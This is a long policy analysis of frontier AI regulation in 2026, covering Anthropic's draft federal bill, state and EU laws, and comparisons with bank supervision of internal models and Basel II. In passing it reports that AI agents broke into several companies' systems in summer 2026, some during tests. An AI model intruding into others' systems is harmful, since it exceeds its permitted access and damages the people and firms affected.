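Anthropic had good reason to fear a power that one official could use alone. In the summer of 2026, the administration used export controls to shut down two of the company's most advanced models. Officials and company executives settled the matter in what Politico called "a whirlwind series of phone calls", according to Bot Mutiny. A developer that earned $50 billion a year from a model would lose about $6 billion in a 45-day suspension, and an administration could use that threat to extract concessions unrelated to safety.

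The FRONTIER Act provides some protection against abuse of emergency orders, because the orders expire and the Secretary has to defend them. It also makes these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft provides much stronger protection but would delay action in a real emergency. A compromise would let the government act at once but require a judge's approval within a few days, which would guard against abuse without leaving the model on sale while the dispute is settled.

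### Anthropic's replies

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics within days. He said Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices as a basis for discussion, and that it did not contain everything the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of his statement.

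Cimino said that the power to halt a model was substantial and that courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody could use the power when needed. He compared the draft with laws on workplace safety and chemical risks. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, replied that under the workplace law a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He thought AI needed at least that speed, because some mistakes with it could be permanent. Cimino also said that the draft did not replace export controls or other national security powers. That is hard to reconcile with Politico's account, in which the text prohibits any other federal "department, agency, or officer" from suspending a model.

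Cimino defended the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion by saying they came directly from California law, but accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. AI agents had broken into several companies' systems that summer, and none of the reported incidents seems to have come near either figure. The draft requires only a risk of such harm, so a smaller incident could still be evidence of that risk, though a company's lawyers would certainly dispute this.

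Anthropic retreated most clearly on preemption. Cimino said the company would rewrite the clause to make clear that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in ensuring that developers could shut down their models. He explained that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a bill that did not limit regulation at either the state or the federal level. The FRONTIER Act's drafters faced the same constraint. But Hashim also notes that the FRONTIER Act would replace the state laws with federal rules that the Commerce Department could tighten, while under Anthropic's draft only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, said Congress should at least offer a regime "that can evolve in time" in return for overriding the states.

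In Hashim's view, the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, because it has good provisions on developers' security and covers failures to contain a model and the risks of AI systems that do AI research.

Amodei went further in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), saying that a federal law should have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to control the general pace of progress. Embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. This partly addresses the worry about friendly auditors, because someone who works inside the company is harder to mislead. Anthropic had already begun working with some embedded evaluators voluntarily.

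Amodei also changed Anthropic's emphasis on preemption. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". In Amodei's view, complying with the federal law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it caused through carelessness. This position is stricter than the one in the October draft, but the words "primarily" and "most" leave room for exceptions, and only bill text would show which ones Anthropic would want.

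### Limits on capability

The request to slow AI development was new. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Altman and Musk both responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf agreed that commercial competition made the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

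OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

Such a scheme needs a measure of ability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as hard for the model as guessing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with his company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards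 reinforcement learning, a training method based on trial and error that can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity.

Kaplan's criticism matters because if developers choose the measure behind a limit, they largely decide when the limit applies. An agreement between developers also does not restrain a company that stays out of it, unless governments turn it into law.

By the end of 2026, then, developers had made requests of four kinds.

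| Kind of request | Examples |
|---|---|
| No new duty | OpenAI, Google and Meta on SB 1047 (2024); lobbying by Google, Microsoft and Meta for a freeze on state laws (2025) |
| Publication only | Anthropic's transparency proposal and its support for SB 53 (2025) |
| Outside testing | Anthropic's June framework and draft bill (2026) |
| Binding limits | Amodei's speed limit (2026); OpenAI's agreed capability limits, if governments enforced them (2026) |

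Anthropic has moved steadily down this table. OpenAI has moved less regularly. It asked for licences in 2023, opposed SB 1047 a year later and returned to the idea of limits in 2026. Meta has conceded the least. The requests near the bottom are also the vaguest. Developers have written detailed wording for publication rules and preemption, while the speed limits are still principles in essays. Cimino said in October that some of Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become policy.

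### Election spending

Developers and their investors have also spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs are campaign groups that may spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future opposes what it calls a patchwork of state laws and favours a single national framework. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act.

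Meta set up its own super PACs to influence state elections. Anthropic funded the other side, announcing in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

On these early figures, Leading the Future had about six times as much money as Anthropic gave to the group's opponents. Brockman gave his money personally, so his donation doesn't prove OpenAI's position, but it seems at odds with the limits he proposed with Altman a year later. The campaign against Bores could also deter legislators who never met a lobbyist from sponsoring safety laws, because they saw a colleague attacked with millions of dollars for doing so. That effect would not appear in any letter or draft bill.

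## Who approves a self-assessment in banking and in AI?

A bank in the European Union needs its supervisor's approval before it can use an internal model to set its capital requirement. None of the main AI laws in America or Europe requires similar approval for a frontier developer's safety framework. Prior approval was a weaker check on banks than it sounds, because supervisors approved many faulty models. But they could later inspect the models and make the banks hold more capital.

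### How a bank gets a model approved

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area and applies the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation to them (EUR-Lex, 2018). Lawmakers have amended the regulation since the 2018 version, but banks still need the ECB's permission to use internal models (ECB, 2026).

Suppose a bank wants to move its loans to medium-sized companies from the standardised approach to the advanced IRB approach. It goes through roughly these steps:

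1. The bank rates borrowers with a suitable system for at least three years and uses the ratings in its own risk management.
2. It gathers at least five years of data on defaults and on the losses that followed. It must add a margin of caution to its estimates, and a larger one where its data or methods are poor.
3. An independent unit within the bank takes charge of the rating system, and the bank tests the model on borrowers and years that it did not use to build it.
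4. The bank shows that the ratings play an essential role in its business, for example in deciding whether to approve a loan.
5. It calculates its capital requirement with the model as a trial, while the standardised figure still applies. The regulation sets no fixed length for this parallel run.
6. It tells the ECB the date of its application at least four months ahead and sends a preliminary package at least two months ahead. The package includes the bank's own assessment of whether it meets the rules, according to the ECB.
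7. Supervisors investigate. The ECB's *Internal model investigations* says that they check how well the model predicts risk, examine its data and computer systems, and challenge its results where they can. The ECB's Governing Council then adopts a decision.

The bank must also document the model well enough for a qualified outsider to rebuild it, according to the ECB's guide. If the bank meets all the conditions, the supervisor must give permission.

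Much of this still depends on the bank. The independent unit has to be free of undue influence, but its staff work for the bank and share its interest in a low capital requirement. The fourth step, the use test, is meant to deal with that problem. A bank that uses its ratings to make loans should lose money if it rates borrowers too favorably. But the regulation lets a bank use one estimate for its capital requirement and another for its own decisions, if the difference is reasonable and the bank documents it. Researchers later found signs in interest rates that some banks knew more about their borrowers than they reported.

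### After permission

A supervisor can approve a model with conditions. A "limitation" restricts the bank's use of the model or adjusts the model's result, for example by adding a fixed percentage to the capital requirement. An "obligation" gives the bank a deadline to correct a fault. If the bank fails to comply with either, the ECB may revoke its permission.

An EU directive that appears in *Prudential Supervision* requires supervisors to review each internal-model permission at least every three years. If a model misses significant risks, supervisors can demand extra capital or apply a higher multiplier to its results.

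A bank also needs permission before it makes a material change to an approved model. Until recently, it often had to run the old and new models side by side while it waited for a decision. Since October 2026, it has been able to adopt a change to a credit risk model soon after sending a complete application, if its internal control function confirms that the new model meets the rules. At first, the new model can lower the bank's capital requirement by no more than 2%. If the current requirement for a group of loans is €1 billion and the new model gives €900 million, the bank must keep at least €980 million. The bank therefore gains little from an optimistic model until the ECB lifts this limit, which it does only after a targeted on-site review, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB streamlines how it supervises banks' internal models* (2026).

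### What approval had missed

When the ECB became the supervisor of these banks in late 2014, it inherited hundreds of models that national authorities had approved. It began a large review of them in 2016. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. Investigators found more than 5,800 faults that the banks had to correct, and about 30% of these were high-severity.

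Estimates of loss given default had the worst results. Among investigations of loans to households and small businesses that covered these estimates, 95% found at least one severe fault in them. The figure for probability of default was 67%. In trading, about 60% of investigations found a severe fault in the bank's value-at-risk (VaR) method.

The ECB followed up with 253 decisions, 74% of which contained a limitation. It estimated that these limitations and the model changes it approved would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by 12%, or about €275 billion. At an 8% capital requirement, that is about €22 billion of extra capital. The ECB (2021) told the press that the banks held more risk than they had previously estimated.

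The 12% does not measure the average bias in the models. Supervisors acted at once where a fault led to too little capital, but had no such urgency when a model was too cautious. The ECB also concentrated on the most important credit models and the topics most likely to make banks' results differ. Some findings arose because the rules had been unclear or national authorities had interpreted them differently.

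Even so, many of these models had been in use for years with official approval, and severe faults were common. The ECB concluded that banks could continue to use them, provided they made the corrections. It could conclude this with some confidence because its inspectors had examined the data and calculations. Inspectors who had only a bank's description of its model would probably have missed most of the faults.

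### What the AI laws require

Developers mostly have to describe their methods, and regulators see much less of the evidence. The table compares three of the main laws. The American and European thresholds are partly based on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
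| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; the framework duty applies above $500 million of annual revenue | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What is published | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to limit risk |
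| What only the regulator sees | Summaries of risks from internal use | Summaries of risks from internal use | Full framework and a detailed report on each model |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Depends on the type of harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

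For a developer with $50 billion of annual revenue, a $1 million penalty equals about ten minutes of revenue, while a penalty of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion.

SB 53 lists the subjects that a framework must cover, such as how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and whether its safeguards are adequate, but it leaves the answers to the developer. A developer that set its danger threshold so high that no model ever reached it would probably still comply. California's attorney general can sue a developer for failing to publish a framework, failing to follow it or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but no official has to decide whether the framework is any good.

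The New York law is similar. It places an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, but developers do not need the office's permission to release a model. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have applied that test regardless of the developer's own framework, but it was removed in negotiations with the governor.

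*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that neither California nor New York has an independent way to verify what developers report. The confidential summaries leave out the underlying test data. New York does require developers to register, so it knows whom to ask, but California has no register. Both laws apply some duties to models that a company uses "extensively" within its own business, but neither defines the word.

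Illinois's SB 315 resembles the California law but also requires large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a developer's description is accurate, which brings the law closer to bank supervision. But audits will be slow compared with the industry. Each would cover about three releases if major models appear about every 110 days, an estimate cited in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025).

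### Europe's stronger powers

The EU comes closest to the banking approach. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign the code set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must include a safety margin, much as banks must add a margin of caution to their estimates. They send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

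The Commission does not approve models in advance. It can demand information, test a model itself, require safeguards, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. These powers resemble those the ECB used in its review, but the Commission has had them only since August 2026 and has no comparable record of using them.

The rules still have a weakness in how they deal with changes to a model. Kwon and Casper note that a provider must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but the provider decides which changes are material. In banking, detailed EU rules define a material change, and a bank must also report smaller changes to its supervisor.

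### The federal government's informal power

An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which American developers can give the government access to a top model up to 30 days before its release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the Commerce Department showed that it could still block models through export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. On 12 June it used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, called this a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System".

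A developer that hands over its model voluntarily therefore knows what could happen if officials object, but knows less about what might make them object. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The state laws specify what developers must publish but give officials no general power to block a model. The federal government has blocked models without publishing the standard it applied.

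The next table compares the powers that regulators have over a firm's own assessment.

| | Approval before use | Minimum standards for the method | Power to reject | Power to impose a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on internal models | Yes | Detailed | Yes | Yes, including extra capital or the standardised approach |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | Subjects to cover; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | No | No |
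| EU AI Act and code | No | General duties in the Act, more detail in the code | Yes, after release | Partly: the Commission can require safeguards |
| US federal practice | Voluntary access, no formal approval | None published | Yes in practice, through export controls | No formal power |

Weber describes internal models as "new governance", in which regulators share work with firms but keep a "benign big gun", a serious power held in reserve. In banking, regulators can stop a bank from using its model. The American states have also asked AI developers to share the work of regulation, but have kept little power in reserve.

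### When a firm can rewrite its own rules

A law that binds a developer to its own framework makes the developer's promises enforceable, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise less. A developer that promises to have two outside teams test every model for a month breaks the law if it releases a model after three weeks of testing. A promise to consider outside testing where appropriate is hard to break.

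SB 53 lets a developer change its framework without anyone's consent, but the developer must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. This makes it harder to abandon a promise quietly, though a company willing to defend the change in public can still make it.

Anthropic's best-known safety commitment shows how little protection this gives. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The new policy promised regular public reports on risk instead. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

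The argument has some force, since one company's pause would not stop its competitors. But a promise to pause is useful mainly when keeping it would hurt the company, and competition was the most likely reason it would from the start. Outsiders may learn more from the reports than they did from the old policy, but the reports do not commit the company to stop.

SB 53 probably did not apply to the change, because the commitment to pause was in Anthropic's older, voluntary policy and not in the separate document it had written to comply with the law. A developer can therefore keep its most demanding promises out of the document that the state can enforce. Even if the commitment had been in that document, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text and an explanation.

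A bank has much less freedom than an AI developer. It needs permission to make a material change to its model, and under the 2018 text of the EU regulation it could not return to the standardised approach to reduce its capital requirement. Its rivals in the EU also face the same rules, so it is under less pressure to give up caution to keep up with them.

### Should AI developers need prior approval?

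The most serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to measure AI's risks well. Supervisors can compare a bank's estimates with thousands of actual defaults, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. Gomez and colleagues describe standards and evaluation methods as still at an early stage, and warn that tests of a model's behaviour go out of date quickly as people find new ways round its safeguards. A model might therefore stop deserving its approval within a few months.

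This is a good reason not to base approval on a single test score, but a much weaker reason to rely on the developer, which has the same poor tests and a strong interest in passing them. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a company's governance, such as who has the authority to stop a release, changes more slowly than its models. A regulator could approve those arrangements for longer periods and test only the models frequently.

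Approval would also need experts, who are scarce and whom developers can pay more than governments can. It could also be slow. The ECB asks banks for four months' notice before an investigation begins, which is already longer than the estimated 110 days between major AI releases. Delays would hold back models that could help doctors or fix security flaws. One way to reduce delay is the ECB's new procedure, which lets banks make a change quickly but withholds most of the benefit until after a review. This is harder to copy for AI because a released model can do harm immediately, but a regulator could allow a limited release first.

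Officials could also misuse licences politically, as they could emergency suspensions, to extract unrelated concessions. But the events of June 2026 show that a government can block models without a licensing law. A statute with published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal would protect developers better than the present arrangement, provided it replaced the informal powers rather than adding to them.

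Official approval can make people too confident. In 2015, investors had reason to think that supervisors had checked the models behind a bank's capital ratio, but the ECB later found severe faults in many of those models. Customers might trust an approved AI model in the same way, and a developer could use the approval in court to argue that it had been careful. The ECB's review found much of what the original approvals had missed, which suggests that approval should be temporary and that inspectors should return.

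The case for prior approval rests on who has to act when the evidence is unclear. Without it, a model stays on sale until the government can justify removing it, by which time customers depend on it and the developer is earning money. Prior approval requires the developer to produce evidence before selling the model, while the regulator can still ask for more. Kwon and Casper draw a comparison with drug companies, which must submit trial plans and results to the American regulator before they can sell a medicine.

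Approval at release would still come too late for some risks. A bank's model cannot lower its capital requirement until the supervisor agrees, but an AI model can cause damage while its developer is testing it or using it internally. In several of the summer 2026 break-ins, AI agents entered other companies' systems during tests. A regulator concerned about such cases would have to set conditions for training and internal use as well.

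An AI regulator would also lack the bank supervisor's easiest remedy. When a supervisor rejects an internal model, the bank uses the standardised approach and carries on lending. AI developers have no standardised safety framework to fall back on, so a regulator that rejects a developer's own framework may have to keep a product worth billions off the market. Developers will know that officials will hesitate to do that on uncertain evidence.

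## Does self-assessment favour the largest firms?

Any bank could apply to use internal models under Basel II, but large banks gained most because the models were expensive to build. AI laws, by contrast, put the main duties on the largest developers and exempt most others. Large developers could still benefit indirectly, though there is little evidence for this.

### How a fixed cost becomes a lower price

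A bank needs data, specialists and computer systems to use the IRB approach, and these don't cost a small bank much less than they cost a large one. America's Community Bankers, an association of smaller lenders, told regulators in July 2003 that a large international bank might spend up to $200 million setting up the advanced version.

In return, a British bank could gain lower risk weights on its mortgages. Basel I gave every mortgage a risk weight of 50%. Under Basel II, the standardised approach cut this to 35% for loans of up to 80% of a home's value, but banks' own models often produced much lower weights. *Specialisation in mortgage risk under Basel II* (Benetton, Eckley and colleagues, 2017) found that by 2015 the average model weight was about 30 percentage points below the standardised one for loans of less than half the home's value.

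The table applies that gap to a £100,000 mortgage on a home worth a little over £200,000. It assumes that shareholders expect to earn 8 percentage points a year more than the bank's lenders do.

| | Standardised approach | Internal model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk weight | 35% | About 5% |
| Capital requirement at 8% | £2,800 | £400 |
| Extra yearly cost of using capital instead of borrowed money | £224 | £32 |

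The bank with a model can charge £192 less a year, or 0.19 percentage points, and give its shareholders the same return. British supervisors usually demanded more capital than the 8% minimum. At 12%, the difference would be 0.29 points.

If the model costs £10 million a year to run, the bank needs about £5.2 billion of such mortgages to break even. A lender with £1 billion of them would save only £1.9 million a year, so it would do better to stay on the standardised approach.

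The small lender's disadvantage is greatest on safe loans. For mortgages above 80% of the home's value, the gap between the standardised and IRB risk weights was less than 15 points. For risky companies without an outside rating, the small lender can even have the advantage, because the IRB formula requires more capital than the standardised approach does.

In *Loan Pricing under Basel Capital Requirements*, Repullo and Suarez (2003) modelled how this would affect business lending if banks competed perfectly. Safe companies would borrow from IRB banks and risky ones from standardised banks. In their simulations, a company with a default probability of 0.03% would pay almost half a percentage point less interest than under Basel I. A company with a probability of 10% would have to pay 0.8 to 2 points more at an IRB bank, so it would borrow elsewhere. The banks that specialised in safe loans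 would not become safer, because they would have less capital and less interest income to absorb losses.

### Which banks do the QIS-5 figures describe?

Lall's contrast between a 26.7% fall and a 1.7% rise in required capital sets a figure for smaller banks against one for large banks. The Basel Committee warned against comparing different samples in this way and published a better comparison, which uses only banks that calculated their requirements under both approaches. These are its results for the Committee's member countries:

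| | Foundation IRB compared with standardised | Advanced IRB compared with foundation IRB |
|---|---|---|
| Large, international banks (Group 1) | −13.3% | −5.1% |
| Other banks (Group 2) | −8.1% | −6.6% |

Models therefore lowered the requirement for both groups. Together, the two steps imply that a large bank would need very roughly 18% less capital under the advanced approach than under the standardised approach for the same assets. This is a better measure of the competitive advantage than Lall's contrast, although the two columns cover different banks.

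Of the 146 Group 2 banks in the study, 113 expected to use one of the IRB approaches, so the divide was not simply between large and small banks. But banks that volunteer for such a study are probably better prepared than most, and Group 2 included some sizeable ones. In the German loan data, very few banks adopted the IRB approach.

Group 2 banks in these countries would need 1.3% less capital under the standardised approach, mainly because mortgages and other consumer loans got lower weights. Basel II therefore put the typical small bank at a disadvantage by cutting its rivals' requirements further, not by raising its own.

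The results were much worse for smaller banks in eight countries outside both the Committee and Europe, including India, Brazil and Indonesia. Their capital requirement under the standardised approach would rise by 38.2%. Most of that increase had little to do with models. The new charge for operational risk added 13 percentage points, and the Committee attributed the rest mainly to loans to governments and stakes in related companies. It cautioned that these banks might not be representative.

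### Objections from small banks and poorer countries

Small American banks had raised the problem in 2001, after learning of it from the second draft. According to Lall, America's Community Bankers wrote that two approaches would "competitively disadvantage many smaller banking institutions". Midwest Bank, a regional lender, complained that 99% of the country's financial institutions could not qualify for the lower requirements.

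By 2003 America's Community Bankers was predicting that small banks would become takeover targets, and that those that survived would struggle to compete for good borrowers and end up with riskier loans. The association wanted regulators to make Basel I more sensitive to risk for every bank and to add complexity only for international ones.

The small banks' argument was sound, although they had a commercial interest in it. A mortgage does not become riskier because a small bank owns it. If two banks have different weights for the same risk, at least one of the weights must be wrong, as Benetton and colleagues point out.

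Authorities in developing countries made a related complaint. The People's Bank of China told the Committee that the proposals mainly served large, complex banks in rich countries, and the Banking Council of South Africa doubted that smaller banks could afford the necessary systems. The Reserve Bank of India (2001) said that many banks could not adopt even the foundation IRB approach.

Lall writes that the Reserve Bank expected a "significant increase" in capital charges because banks in developing countries would not qualify for internal ratings. In its letter, however, the Reserve Bank attributed the increase to the proposals as a whole. For example, it objected to an operational risk charge that the Committee had based on figures from six international banks. It also calculated that a 150% weight for overdue loans would lower the Indian banking system's capital ratio by 0.31 percentage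 points.

The Reserve Bank of India wanted more banks to be able to use internal ratings, not to abolish them. It proposed that ordinary banks rate their own borrowers and that supervisors assign a fixed weight to each rating, using default data pooled from several banks. This would have spread much of the cost of modelling across the banking system. The Committee added a simplified standardised approach, which the Reserve Bank acknowledged in its comments on the 2003 draft, but this used official weights instead of banks' ratings.

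Large foreign banks did not expect to gain everywhere. In a 2002 speech that Griffith-Jones and colleagues quote, Stanley Fischer of Citigroup said the Basel II draft would almost double the risk weight on his bank's consumer loans in emerging markets. A local bank competing with Citigroup for those customers had less to fear than a British building society competing with large banks for safe mortgages.

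### What happened to British mortgages

The British data allow a direct test because Basel II changed the weights suddenly in 2008. Benetton and colleagues studied about 7 million mortgages issued between 2005 and 2015, comparing lenders that adopted the IRB approach with those that did not, before and after the change. The financial crisis came at about the same time and may have affected one group more, so they also compared each lender's safer loans with its riskier ones. This comparison removes the effect of the crisis if it raised a lender's costs equally on all its mortgages.

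After the change, IRB lenders increased their discount for safer loans (up to 75% of the home's value) by 0.31 percentage points more than standardised lenders did. These loans' share of new lending also rose by 11 percentage points more at IRB lenders than at standardised lenders. This supports, at least for mortgages, Kupiec's 2001 prediction that riskier borrowers would move to banks on the standardised approach.

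The crisis could still have made large lenders unusually keen on safe borrowers, so the researchers looked separately at 2009 to 2015. In those years, a risk weight one percentage point lower reduced the interest rate by about 0.01 points. For a typical borrower with a mortgage of half the home's value, the 30-point gap in risk weights was worth around £170 a year. *Capital requirements and mortgage pricing* (Garbarino, Kirwin and colleagues, 2021), the later version of the study, found that rates fell by 0.10 to 0.16 points for each percentage point off the capital requirement. For the mortgage in the table, that is a price advantage of 0.24 to 0.38 points.

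A price gap of this size could move a lender several places down a comparison website. *Leverage Regulation and Market Structure* (Benetton, 2018) models borrowers' choices and competition between lenders, and estimates that large lenders' regulatory advantage made new mortgage lending 20% to 30% more concentrated. The estimate depends on how well the model describes what borrowers and lenders would have done under other rules.

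Riskier mortgages became concentrated at lenders with less sophisticated risk management, which probably made those lenders more likely to fail. But the largest banks, whose failure would do the most damage, ended up with safer mortgages.

### Where the effect was small

In the 2017 version of the British study, lower capital requirements had a clear effect on prices only at lenders with little capital to spare. A bank that already holds far more than the minimum gains less when the minimum is lowered.

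Competition also matters less where large and small banks serve different customers, because a large bank's cheaper capital doesn't help it much with a customer it can't assess. *Bank Size and Risk-Taking under Basel II* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2006) cites Allen Berger's research on lending to small American businesses. Berger concluded in 2004 that the competitive effects were likely to be small, because large banks tend to base their lending on accounts and other hard data, while small banks rely more on knowing the borrower.

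Hakenes and Schnabel reply that banks also compete for deposits. In their model, a large bank that adopts the IRB approach needs less capital for safe loans, so it can offer savers a higher interest rate, which small banks have to match. That cuts the small banks' profits and gives them more reason to gamble on risky loans, so total risk in the economy may rise even if every risk weight is correct. The harm in the model arises because the IRB approach is optional and only large banks can afford it. If all banks used it and the fixed cost was low, the result would be better than with flat requirements.

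### AI laws put the duties on large developers

AI developers get no benefit comparable to lower capital requirements for assessing themselves. Under the California and New York laws, only frontier developers with more than $500 million of annual revenue must write a safety framework, so smaller rivals avoid that cost. The banking equivalent would be a law that made large banks document their risk methods, exempted small banks and gave neither group lower capital requirements.

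The European Union's rules are less favourable to small companies because they depend on training compute, not revenue. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ would cost about $140 million.

Critics still argue that safety laws protect the leading developers. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering and said state regulation was damaging start-ups. A large company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more, but a law that exempts most competitors is poorly suited to this. The criticism is more plausible when it concerns companies that outgrow the exemption, developers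 of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), or stricter laws that may follow.

### How the leading developers could still gain

Compliance costs are highest, relative to revenue, for a company that has just crossed a threshold. If writing a framework, running tests and paying auditors costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.02% for one earning $50 billion. A $1 million fine would likewise be a hundred times larger relative to the smaller company's revenue. Such costs might persuade a developer to sell itself to a larger one instead of growing. But $10 million is small compared with the $140 million of computing in the example above, and that figure excludes staff and failed experiments. Training costs probably keep far more companies out of the market than these laws do.

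Publication rules can burden small firms even when they look neutral. Haselmann and colleagues report that during the Basel III talks, European regulators allowed strict disclosure standards that weighed most on small banks, which had fewer customers over whom to spread the cost. AI laws avoid much of this problem by exempting firms below certain thresholds, so lowering those thresholds later would increase the burden on small firms.

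Leading developers also benefit when lawmakers copy their existing practices. Anthropic, for example, already had a safety framework, while a newcomer has to build one from nothing, and the newcomer's approach to safety may not fit the required headings well. But a company that pays for careful testing is at a disadvantage against one that skips it, and a law can remove that disadvantage. Anthropic would have reason to support such a law whether it wanted to burden its rivals or to stop them from undercutting it.

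Preemption of state laws could help companies of any size. A single national rule may be worth more to a start-up than to Google, because a start-up can less easily afford lawyers in many states. But state framework laws mostly exempt start-ups already, so the main savings from preempting those laws would go to the large developers that have to comply with them.

Access to officials is harder to value. Without a published federal standard, a developer learns what officials want mainly by talking to them. Companies with staff in Washington and long-standing contacts will find this easier than new entrants will. Yet Anthropic had such contacts and still faced the export controls of June 2026.

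Open-weight developers have the strongest complaint, because a law that required developers to be able to withdraw their models would favour companies that keep them closed. A company that runs a model on its own servers can obey an order to suspend it within hours, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. The law would also hurt the many small businesses and researchers who build on free models. The difference in treatment may be justified, because users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and its release is irreversible. The burden also does not always fall on the weaker competitor, since Meta, one of the world's richest companies, has released many open-weight models.

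### Little evidence either way

The developers' behaviour is some evidence against the claim that safety laws protect them. Several of the largest opposed SB 1047 or lobbied for a freeze on state laws. They would have had less reason to do so if they had expected such laws to shut out competitors. But a company could oppose a strict law and still welcome a mild one whose requirements it already meets. Many of the investors who say that regulation harms start-ups own shares in AI companies, so they also have money at stake.

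AI has no equivalent of the British mortgage study yet. The state laws are too recent, and the technology and the market have changed so fast that a simple before-and-after comparison would show little. The cost figures above are only illustrative. Researchers could look for developers that keep their revenue just below $500 million or stop training just short of 10²⁶ operations. But so few companies are near either threshold that even several years of data might not settle the question.

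## Are AI developers following the banks' pattern?

Like the large banks, AI developers know more about their products than regulators do. New AI laws largely adopt the companies' existing practices, and some became much weaker between draft and enactment. But developers face organised opponents and disagree with each other, and the laws gave them new duties, whereas Basel II relaxed an existing one for banks. The table has a verdict on each point.

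| Point of comparison | Large banks and Basel II | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to rule-makers | Their association was ready when the first draft appeared | Partial match |
| Lead in data and expertise | Regulators relied on banks' data and methods | Match |
| Staff moving between firms and government | The Committee's chairman had spent 22 years at a bank | Partial match |
| Rules that adopt company practice | VaR models and internal ratings | Match |
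| Weakening between draft and final text | Lower weights for securitised loans, no special charge for credit derivatives | Match |
| No organised opposition | Small banks objected late | Mismatch |
| Agreement among leading firms | Large banks broadly agreed on internal ratings | Mismatch |
| Relief from an earlier rule | Models replaced fixed risk weights | Mismatch |
| Measurable gain | Regulators could calculate the capital saving | Mismatch |
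| Closed negotiations | Private meetings, no published minutes | Partial match |

### Three studies of industry influence

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 policy experts from government, research and civil society in January and February 2024. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. In 15 of the interviews, the experts named agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems and solutions officials consider, as an important channel of influence. In 13, they named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners.

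Most of the experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. Most did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They gave these opinions before any of the state framework laws existed, and people inside the companies might have described events differently.

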